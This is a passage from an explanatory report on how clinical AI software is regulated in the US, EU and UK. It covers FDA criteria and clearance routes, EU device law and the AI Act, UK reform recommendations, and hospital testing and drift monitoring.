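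The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January, corrected a version from 6 January and binds neither the FDA nor makers. Makers apply the criteria to their own products. A maker who disagrees with the FDA's interpretation can rely on the wording of the Act instead, but risks enforcement.

### The four criteria

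Software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
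4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Software that reads mammograms, screens eye images or triages scans fails the criterion on images and signals, so it is a device. For other data, the FDA distinguishes single measurements from patterns. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, as are hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen. A radiologist's written report is also medical information, so software that works from the report can be exempt from regulation, but software that reads the scan can't.

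The FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses, ranked or unranked, as a recommendation, but not a single specific diagnosis or an instruction, which it regards as directing the decision instead of supporting it. The exemption also excludes software that advises patients, because the Act limits it to software for health care professionals. A language model sold to tell the public what may be wrong with them is therefore a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules for some patient software.

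The FDA recommends that makers disclose the intended patients, the inputs, how they developed the software, the data it is based on and the validation results, so that doctors can independently review its recommendations. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data for the patient in question. The FDA holds that disclosure is never enough for urgent decisions, because the doctor won't have time to read it.

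None of the criteria sets a minimum accuracy, but the Act lets the health secretary bring a product back under FDA control by finding, after public comment, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse consequences.

### Examples from the guidance

The table applies the criteria to cases that the FDA describes.

| Software | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks abnormalities on a scan and rates their severity | Device | Analyses an image and gives a specific diagnostic output |
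| Detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and raises an alert | Device | Gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Warns that two drugs interact | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Meets the other three criteria |
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules | Gives one output, but only one is clinically appropriate |
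| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | Supports an urgent decision |
| Suggests one diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are highly improbable | Device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules | Same as for the long-term heart score |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without disclosing its basis | Device | The doctor can't review the reasons |

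The sepsis example fits Epic's model, which reads no images but produces an alert that staff have to act on quickly.

The FDA does not check whether the long-term heart score gives accurate probabilities. A company could sell a score in the United States without FDA review even if it were as badly calibrated as the Framingham score was in Britain, as long as it used accepted inputs and disclosed its basis. If the company added genetic variants with no established relevance, the FDA would want evidence.

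The mammography follow-up tool is regulated as a device only because its maker discloses too little. It meets the other conditions for exemption because it works from the written report, offers a list of options and supports a decision that isn't urgent. The maker has told doctors that it trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but not which items in the record the software uses, how the cases varied by clinic, breast density or ethnicity, or which factors led to a particular recommendation. The maker could take the tool out of FDA control by disclosing these details, even if it corrected none of the tool's errors.

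### What changed in 2026

In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation, or a risk score for a specific disease, as a regulated device. The 2026 version keeps this interpretation, but the FDA promises not to enforce it where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

In 2022, the FDA also had a rule about urgent decisions in the criterion on recommendations. The agency has since removed it from that criterion but still considers urgency under independent review, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The new promise excuses only a failure on the recommendation criterion, so it doesn't cover an urgent alert, which now fails on independent review.

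Industry objects that the FDA has added conditions that Congress did not write. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group of software makers and other companies, petitioned the agency in 2023 to withdraw the 2022 version of its guidance for this reason. The Act mentions neither the number of recommendations nor the time available. The objection is strong for software that gives a single recommendation, since one recommendation is still a recommendation. The 2026 version only partly answers it, because the FDA still considers such software an unauthorised device and doesn't need Congress's approval to withdraw its promise not to act against the makers. The objection is weaker for urgent decisions, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review the basis for an alert, however much the maker has published.

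The opposite objection is that the policy is too lax. The independent-review criterion rests on the assumption that doctors who can check the software's reasons won't rely on it too heavily. Yet in the American X-ray experiment, explanations did little to stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. Planted errors also misled doctors trained to use AI in the Pakistani trial, whose written cases are closer to what the guidance exempts. The exemption for a single diagnosis has a further weakness, because it applies when the alternatives are "highly improbable" and the maker's software determines whether they are. If the software gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, the exemption covers the advice that most needs checking.

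The burden of reviewing every reminder and drug warning would far outweigh the protection it gave. But outsiders can test a single diagnosis or probability against patients' outcomes, so the FDA could make its promise conditional on a published external validation. It now only recommends that makers describe their validation results, and it has no routine way of checking them.

### Three routes to market

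The law sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need. General controls, such as registration and labelling rules, are enough for Class I. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices need individual approval. Any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in Class III, however low its risk, until the FDA decides otherwise.

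| Route | When makers use it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate |
| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General and special controls can give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
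| Premarket approval | The device remains in Class III | The device's own evidence gives that assurance |

FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries (CBER)* explains that a company no longer has to fail a 510(k) review before requesting De Novo classification. Once the agency grants a request, competitors can use the device as a predicate. IDx-DR, an autonomous eye exam, took this route in 2018. In premarket approval, the most demanding route, the maker describes its manufacturing in full, often undergoes an inspection before approval, and files annual reports afterwards.

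### What "substantially equivalent" proves

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as its predicate. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The comparison shows that the new product is about as good as one the FDA already allows, but not that either improves patients' health. Clearance seldom requires a study of patient outcomes, which is partly why few of the 1,357 authorised AI devices had one.

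The two products also need not be tested on the same patients. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an FDA order on skin-cancer software, says the agency may clear devices of one type on the basis of different kinds of study. This can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose the predicate finds 95% of advanced cancers and 65% of early ones, and its maker tested it on equal numbers of each, giving a sensitivity of 80%. A competitor finds only 90% and 60%, but 70% of the cancers in its test set are advanced, so its sensitivity is 81%. The competitor's reported sensitivity is slightly higher, but it would miss five more of every hundred cancers at either stage. Reviewers can detect this only if both makers report sensitivity by stage.

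### Special controls for skin-cancer software

That order, which took effect on 24 April 2026, covers devices that analyse a suspicious skin lesion and give a classification to a doctor trained in skin cancer. The FDA had individually approved two, MelaFind in 2011 and Nevisense in 2017, both in Class III. The order moved this type of device to Class II, so competitors can now seek 510(k) clearance instead of individual approval.

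Its special controls are unusually specific. Testing must "demonstrate superior accuracy of device-aided users' diagnostic characterization of the indicated lesions", compared with doctors working unaided. On its own, the software must show "at least 90% sensitivity" for lesions with high metastatic potential, meaning those likely to spread, or the maker must justify a lower figure. The maker must also:

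- give a clinical justification for the specificity
- have typical users, such as dermatologists, select the test lesions
- report results by age, body site and skin type
- state on the label that the software is not a standalone diagnosis

The order does not specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach 90%. A device could reach 90% by flagging nearly every lesion, so the requirements on specificity and on doctors' accuracy matter more than that figure.

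In July 2022, most members of an expert panel advising the FDA thought there was too little information to write adequate controls. They wanted to know how the devices performed in ordinary practice. The FDA replied in the Federal Register that published studies, the MelaFind application and the agency's own databases of malfunctions, injuries and recalls were enough, especially for software that only assists a trained doctor. The databases are weak evidence on missed cancers, because a melanoma that the software missed may not be discovered for months, and by then the doctor may not connect it with the device or report it.

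The FDA responded by requiring surveillance after sale, under a protocol it must find appropriate. But it can waive this requirement if it judges the evidence from before sale sufficient, so the protection depends on how often it grants waivers.

### Software that flags heart conditions

On 11 September 2026, an FDA order wrote the Class II classification of "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" into the regulations. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, notes that the classification had applied since 3 August 2023, when the agency granted a De Novo request from the company Viz.ai.

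Viz.ai's Viz HCM checks electrocardiograms for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and notifies a clinician who can order further tests. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls attached to the 2023 decision, which differ in several ways from those for skin-cancer software.

| | Skin-cancer software | Heart notification software |
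|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 90% sensitivity for the most dangerous lesions, or a justification | None; the maker sets goals and justifies them by the risks of follow-up tests |
| Doctors' accuracy with the software | Must be better than without it | No requirement, but the maker must assess the risk that users misread the output |
| Test data | Patients typical of those the device is for | Real-world data from at least three "geographically diverse" sites not used in training |
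| After sale | Surveillance, unless the FDA waives it | No requirement among the special controls |
| Warning on the label | Not a standalone diagnosis | The absence of a flag does not rule out follow-up |

The Viz HCM study used 3,196 past electrocardiograms, 291 of them from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Sensitivity was 68.4% and specificity 99.1%. About one patient in 500 has the condition, so the FDA reports a positive predictive value of 13.7%, compared with about 89% in the study, where the disease was much more common. Among 100,000 patients, the software would find 137 of the 200 cases, miss 63 and raise about 860 false alarms.

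The FDA accepted the false alarms because the disease is hard to diagnose and follow-up carries little risk. Its summary also mistakenly cites the high specificity as a reason to accept the risk of missed cases, because specificity describes only people without the disease. A better argument is that the software runs alongside ordinary care, so a patient it misses is no worse off than without it, provided that no doctor takes the missing flag as reassurance.

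The study also shows how loosely makers can meet a special control. Two of its three "geographically diverse" hospitals are in Boston, and the third is in Salem, about 25 kilometres away. Sensitivity was 74% and 70% at the Boston hospitals and 58% in Salem. It was 75% in men and 61% in women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 100. The controls require makers to report such differences but set no minimum for any group.

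The reference standard also has a weakness. One cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart and any imaging, and patients with no imaging and no mention of the disease counted as healthy, though some may have had it undiagnosed. The 68.4% therefore describes patients whom doctors had already identified, while the software is meant to find those they missed.

Later products have extended the category beyond one rare disease. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists seven types of software under the same regulation, including software for coronary artery disease, weak pumping of the heart and high blood pressure. The category excludes software that detects abnormal heart rhythms but includes software that predicts the risk of one, atrial fibrillation. All seven types are meant to prompt further tests, but each disease needs its own accuracy goals.

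FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024) says that special controls tend to be "high level", and that competitors use the published summary of the first device's evidence to learn what the FDA really expects. Competitors can see from the Viz HCM summary that a sensitivity of 68% and three hospitals in one part of Massachusetts were enough for the first product.

### Changes approved in advance

A maker that changes a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the intended use. Retraining a model can affect safety or effectiveness that much, so a company that retrained every few months might have to file each time. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker describe future changes in its original application and, once the plan is authorised, make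 them without filing again.

In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks that such a plan for AI describe the planned changes, set out the methods for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of the screening software plans to retrain it each year as clinics buy new mammography machines. The plan might allow a new version only if the confidence interval for its sensitivity lies entirely above 75%. If the true sensitivity is 80%, then by the sample-size formula an 80% chance of passing requires about 560 cancers, or about 70,000 screening examinations, for each update. The maker will be tempted to reuse the same test set every year, so the plan should state how often the maker must collect new test patients. It should also require comparing each version with the one the FDA authorised, so that small losses can't add up over successive updates.

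In June the FDA (2026) placed in Class II radiology software that measures structures on scans and has a predetermined change control plan. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* makes the planned modifications part of the device's design specifications. Individual products can also include a plan in a 510(k). Heartvue.Proton, which measures the heart on magnetic resonance scans, received clearance with one about five and a half months after its application, according to Hodson (2026), in *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform*.

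A plan covers changes that the maker chooses and tests, but some software keeps learning from patients during use. In the skin-cancer order, the FDA said that such software would very likely raise different questions from MelaFind and Nevisense, whose algorithms are fixed, and so could not use them as predicates.

The FDA brought these expectations together in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The agency asks makers to describe the training and test data, report accuracy for different groups of patients, explain how clinicians will use the output, and say how they will monitor performance after sale. It also suggests publishing a short summary of each model, called a model card. Draft guidance is not in effect, and even final guidance is nonbinding, but makers can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers are likely to ask for.

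The regulatory system was designed for companies selling finished products and fits poorly with hospitals that build their own models. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS consulted support the plan. The case for separate rules is that a hospital can test a model on the patients it will serve. But the hospital would be judging its own work, so the rules would need an outside check.

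### Health-record and anti-discrimination rules

Two other federal rules apply whether or not the software is a device. The first covers electronic health record software certified by the US health department. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to give users 31 items of information about the tool, including its purpose, its training data, its accuracy on outside data and any tests of fairness. A hospital can use this information to judge a sepsis model or risk score before switching it on.

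In December 2025 the department proposed removing these items as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. The cut would save developers work, but it conflicts with the FDA's approach to exempt software, which depends on doctors being able to see the basis for a recommendation. Hospitals would have to obtain the same information by contract for any risk score that the FDA does not review, and small hospitals have little bargaining power.

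The anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal health money. Since May 2025, it has required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It targets tools like the older kidney formula. The rule sets no limit on differences in error rates, and it does not ban these inputs, which can make a prediction more accurate.

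Checking a tool's inputs for sensitive variables such as race won't reveal every unfair tool. The cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked only for race would have missed its bias. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing the software's scores with how ill patients in each group are.

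## European Union and United Kingdom: device law, the AI Act and planned changes

European Union law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. A program that lists possible diagnoses from typed symptoms may therefore be exempt from the FDA's rules in the United States but need an independent assessment before clinics in the EU can use it. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers software that interprets tests on blood and tissue samples.

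### Rule 11

The MDR sorts devices into four classes of rising risk (I, IIa, IIb and III), and its Rule 11 sets the class for software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default, but IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is also IIa, or IIb if a change in the vital signs it follows could mean immediate danger. All other software is Class I.

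A literal reading of the rule would put most diagnostic software in Class III, because a missed cancer, clot or infection can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, avoids this in its non-binding guidance by classifying software by both the seriousness of the patient's condition and the influence of the software's output.

| Patient's condition | Output makes the diagnosis or treatment decision | Output steers the next step, as in triage or early warning | Output is background information |
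|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Sepsis can kill within hours, so it counts as critical. An alert like Epic's is Class IIb because it warns staff of early signs and leaves the diagnosis to them. The clause on vital signs also puts it in Class IIb. Software that diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics itself would be Class III.

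The class of image-reading software depends on its role. Most cancers found at screening are treatable, and the decision can wait for days, so the "serious" row seems to fit mammography, though an assessor could argue for "critical". On the "serious" row, software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist is IIa, and software that reports a mammogram as normal without a radiologist is IIb. On the "critical" row, they would be IIb and III respectively. The guidance's one firm example is software that analyses images to decide treatment for acute stroke, which is in Class III.

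A device's accuracy does not affect its class, so a sepsis alert that catches a third of cases is in the same class as one that catches four fifths.

### What a notified body checks

The maker of an ordinary Class I device declares for itself that the device meets the law. From Class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Rule 11 puts diagnostic software in Class IIa or higher, so nearly all of it needs a certificate.

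Older products are an exception. Under the directive that preceded the MDR, makers could place much diagnostic software in Class I. A maker that signed its declaration of conformity for such software by May 2021 and applied to a notified body by May 2024 may keep selling the software until the end of 2028, as long as its design and purpose do not change significantly. European hospitals may therefore still be using diagnostic software that no independent body has finished assessing.

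The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews the technical file of every Class III device, but only a sample of the files for the maker's Class IIa and IIb devices. A certificate lasts at most five years. Makers must also update a safety report every year for Class IIb and III devices and at least every two years for Class IIa devices.

The technical file has to contain a clinical evaluation, which is the maker's case, based on clinical data, that the device is safe and performs as intended. For software, the Coordination Group's guidance divides it into three parts. For a sepsis alert, the maker would have to show that:

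1. the things the score measures are linked to sepsis, for instance from published research
2. the software calculates the score correctly and reliably from the data it receives
3. the score identifies sepsis in the intended patients, with results such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

The third part can use past records. The MDR defines clinical benefit to include outcomes related to diagnosis, so a maker can generally rely on evidence of accuracy without showing that patients live longer. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, with exceptions for those closely based on a device already on sale.

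The MDR requires diagnostic devices to have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose", and makers to state the limits of that accuracy, but it gives no figure. The maker decides how much clinical evidence is enough and justifies the decision to the notified body. Outsiders can seldom check that decision, because the MDR requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and Class III devices. A hospital choosing between two Class IIb sepsis alerts has to ask the makers for their evidence, whereas the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears.

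### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Rule 11 therefore determines how both laws treat diagnostic software. The maker's main duties are as follows.

| Duty | What the maker must do | What the Act leaves open |
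|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance | Which measures and thresholds |
| Data quality | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing | How many patients, in total or in each group |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and resist automation bias | Whether a doctor must look at every case |
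| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it, with the measures used, in the instructions | The level |

None of these duties specifies an error rate. A single figure would make no sense because the Act covers recruitment and border-control software as well as medical devices, but it doesn't set figures by type of product either. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and leaves the maker to justify its own threshold. The maker also chooses the measure, and the Act doesn't mention sensitivity. A maker could declare overall accuracy, which looks high for almost any test of a rare disease, though a competent notified body should reject it.

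The AI Act's duty of human oversight does not rule out software that decides alone. The Act requires oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, so a screening programme whose software clears mammograms on its own could perhaps comply by having radiologists check a sample of them. The provision on automation bias looks weak because it relies largely on the people overseeing the system to stay aware that they may trust it too much, and bad AI advice has misled even doctors trained to use AI.

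The Act's most useful addition may be that it lets notified bodies obtain the maker's training and test data where they need it. If the maker's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. With the data, a notified body could find test patients who also appear in the training data, an error that is hard to detect from a written report.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a 2026 amendment also adds an article that lets makers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data afterwards. The article does not require them to check for bias.

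### The missing standards

The details are meant to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A maker that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and the other duties by April 2025, but they missed that date. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. When lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, they acknowledged that the standards were not yet in place, according to Taylor Wessing.

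Device makers already use other standards, including ISO 13485 for quality management, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software development. ISO 14971 leaves the maker to decide how much risk is acceptable. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, describes how to measure a classifier's performance. None of them sets a minimum sensitivity for any disease. The coming standard on accuracy probably won't either, because it has to cover every kind of high-risk AI. Figures for a particular use would have to come from another source, such as WHO's targets for tuberculosis tests.

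### The dates

The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when it confirmed that standards were available. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, insisted on a fixed date. The duties will therefore apply from that date even if the standards are late again.

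A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption is less useful for classifiers than for scanners. A maker that retrains its mammogram reader as clinics buy new machines could lose the exemption with the first update, so a maker that wants to keep it has a reason to put off retraining, even if accuracy is falling. Once a device has passed an assessment under the Act, changes that the maker planned and described at that assessment don't trigger a new one. A device sold under the exemption has had no such assessment, so it presumably can't use this route.

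The same regulation keeps medical devices under both device law and the AI Act for now. The trade associations MedTech Europe and BVMed had asked for a single route through device law, and Parliament had proposed one, but the final text grants a single route only to machinery. For medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing, the Commission gained the power to switch off particular AI Act requirements where the MDR or IVDR already imposes an equivalent. Until it does so, makers must meet both sets of requirements.

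### The proposal to revise device law

On 16 December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR that would relax the classification of some devices, end the five-year limit on certificates, and make notified bodies' timetables predictable, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. A new Rule 11 would allow some software that now needs a notified body into Class I. The AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, and the ordinary device assessment would cover the requirements for AI.

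Under the present AI Act, software that dropped to Class I would also stop being high-risk, because that status depends on needing assessment by a notified body. A symptom checker reclassified in this way would no longer need independent assessment under device law or have to meet the AI Act's data and accuracy requirements. For software that stayed in a higher class, the effect would depend on how many of the Act's requirements the Commission wrote into the device rules. Leaving out notified bodies' power to run their own tests would be a serious loss.

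Parliament's health committee had taken its position on the reform by 3 December 2026, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* (Pharmazeutische Zeitung). *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* (RAPS) reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version, so none of the proposal is law as of 6 December.

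Industry's main complaint is double regulation, in which a maker documents risk management, data and monitoring under two laws for one product. Many of the duties do overlap, which is a good reason to merge the paperwork but doesn't show that software needs less independent checking. The industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many of the changes in the committee's draft report (*Medizinprodukte-Verordnung*, 2026).

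In its statement *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, welcomes progress on the reform but warns that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks. The warning is still plausible for software, because the five-year renewal is one of the few times an outsider re-examines the whole file.

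A slow or expensive assessment can keep a useful product from patients, particularly one for a rare disease with few buyers. But patients can't judge a classifier's accuracy themselves, and the law doesn't require a public summary of the evidence for Class IIa and IIb devices, so patients depend on the notified body more than hospitals do.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules based on the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Makers of low-risk devices declare their own conformity, and approved bodies, the British equivalent of notified bodies, assess medium-risk and high-risk devices. Regulations that took effect in June 2025 require makers to have a plan for monitoring their devices after sale, to report and investigate serious problems, and to tell customers about them, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls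 for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains.

Britain has no Rule 11, so software that the MDR would put in Class IIa can sometimes be sold there as Class I with no outside assessment. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare identified this as a weakness. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no legal powers. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government accepted all of them on 6 October.

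The government's acceptance of the recommendations does not change the law. The table separates the rules in force, the recommendations and the government's promises. The recommendations come mainly from HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* and the promises from MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

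| | Law now | Recommended | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Makers of low-risk devices assess themselves | New classification, with more oversight of some Class I software | Consultation in 2027 |
| Evidence before sale | One assessment for medium-risk and high-risk devices | Staged authorisation, starting with supervised use | To "explore" staged routes |
| Updates | The same rules as for other devices | Changes that the MHRA authorises in advance | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
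| Monitoring | A plan, incident reports and corrective action | Regular performance reports and public safety information | Trials with selected products |
| Responsibility | Device law puts most duties on the maker | Duties shared with hospitals through contracts, and redress for patients | Work with health bodies on redress |

A full timetable is due by spring 2027. The trials will run in AI Airlock, the MHRA's scheme for testing rules on real products. Its third phase focuses on monitoring products after sale.

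The Commission compares staged authorisation to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would work under close supervision until it had proved safe and accurate in practice. This could produce the evidence on doctors and software working together that most devices lack, but the first stage would have to be large. At the invented programme's prevalence, a screening site that examines 20,000 women a year sees about 160 cancers, so it would need three and a half years to collect the 560 or so needed to show that a model with 80% sensitivity exceeds 75%. Four sites could collect them within a year, but interval cancers would take up to three years more to appear. The MHRA would need to decide beforehand what results would end the supervised stage or the product's use.

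The recommendations on monitoring have wide support. HTN reports that in findings the MHRA published earlier in 2026, 65% of respondents wanted more done on surveillance after sale, and 61% thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that a system's performance can change in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the results of Epic's sepsis model at different hospitals support his point. Regular reports would also show the regulator a gradual loss of accuracy, which is easy to miss in existing incident reports because no single missed case reveals it.

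The Commission wants contracts to state which risk controls the maker provides and which the hospital provides, so that frontline staff don't have all the responsibility after installation. A large teaching hospital can negotiate such a contract and employ people to carry out its side, but the arrangement could burden a small hospital, which may sign whatever the maker offers. The Commission also recommends a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a product. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission, said that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. The Commission wants fines for makers that break the rules. It does not recommend a minimum accuracy, although members of the public in the Health Foundation's workshops named accuracy as their top priority.

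## Installing the software in a hospital and monitoring it

A clearance or certificate covers the software as its maker tested it. Each hospital has its own scanners, patients and staff, so it has to test the software before anyone relies on it and keep checking it afterwards.

### Testing it silently

A hospital can begin with a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the software processes patients as they arrive but nobody treating them sees the results. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS example, in which the results of the silent period helped to set up the software and write its safety case. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found no clear guidelines for silent trials and wide variation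 in how hospitals run them and what they measure.

A silent test shows how many alerts staff will get, and when. In Tuttle and colleagues' silent run of Epic's sepsis model, 13.6% of the scores in a patient's first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores. Staff who receive new patients would get far more alerts per score than staff on the wards, a difference that a hospital-wide average would not show.

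For a rare disease, a silent test measures sensitivity much less precisely. Suppose one site in the invented screening programme examines 20,000 women a year, of whom 160 have cancer. A three-month silent test would include about 40 cancers, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points. The site would do better to run the software on stored images from the last three years, which include about 480 cancers and would narrow the margin to under four points. If the software found 355 of the 480, its sensitivity would be 74%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 78%. If the maker's figure were 80%, chance would not explain the gap, and the site should look for a cause, such as its scanners or its mix of patients, before going live.

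Hospitals often have no biopsy to check the software against, so they use the radiologist's report instead. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) includes an audit that does this for collapsed lungs in its guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. Experts review each X-ray on which the software and the report disagree. During the silent phase, the hospital also calculates the share of all confirmed cases that the software found and the radiologist missed.

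This method overstates sensitivity because nobody reviews the X-rays on which the radiologist and the software were both wrong. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung. The radiologists find 90 and the software finds 80, including five that the radiologists missed. The audit counts only 95 cases, so the software's measured sensitivity is 84% instead of 80%.

### Threshold, authority and a staged start

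The harm of a missed case relative to a false alarm determines the threshold, but the hospital also has to check that its staff can follow up the flags. At the 20,000-screen site, the programme's original threshold has 80% sensitivity and produces about eight flags a week, while the lower threshold has 88% sensitivity and produces about 18. If the clinic can examine only 12 women a week, the lower threshold creates a queue that grows by about six every week and delays diagnosis for the women in it who have cancer. The hospital then has to add appointments or keep the higher threshold. Some products don't let hospitals adjust the settings, and *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local calibration only where the product supports it and the law permits it.

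Someone must also have the power to switch the software off. Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has it before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). He heads ECRI, an American non-profit that collects reports of problems with medical devices. The article distinguishes between overriding one result, suspending the software across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. A clinician must be able to override a result on the spot. Decisions to suspend the software or declare it safe to restart need a named person who is reachable at night, and staff need to know how to work without it.

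*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use. For each algorithm, the clinic first runs a limited rollout to check that the right images reach it and that results come back in time. Volunteer radiologists then test it in their normal work. If it proves safe and useful, the clinic releases it to everyone, usually at one site before the others. Once an algorithm is in use, the hospital should repeat the audit from the silent phase, because staff now see the results and may read the images differently.

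### Why performance changes

Drift is a change in the data after installation that can make software less accurate. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish two kinds. In covariate shift, the patients or images change, for example when a clinic starts to see older people. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the disease changes, such as when a new virus causes the fever and fast pulse that used to suggest bacterial infection.

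A change in imaging equipment can suddenly alter a classifier's output. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that upgraded its mammography software. The share of examinations that the AI flagged then tripled, to nearly 50%. The new software had altered the contrast and processing of the images. A threshold set for the upgraded software brought the rate back to normal and kept sensitivity high.

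The diagnostic software itself also changes. In a second case from the College, a hospital compared how two versions of a tool that measures lung nodules had analysed the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. A hospital can trace such a change only if it knows which version it was running. Since October 2024, British rules have required an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images, with version numbers and installation dates.

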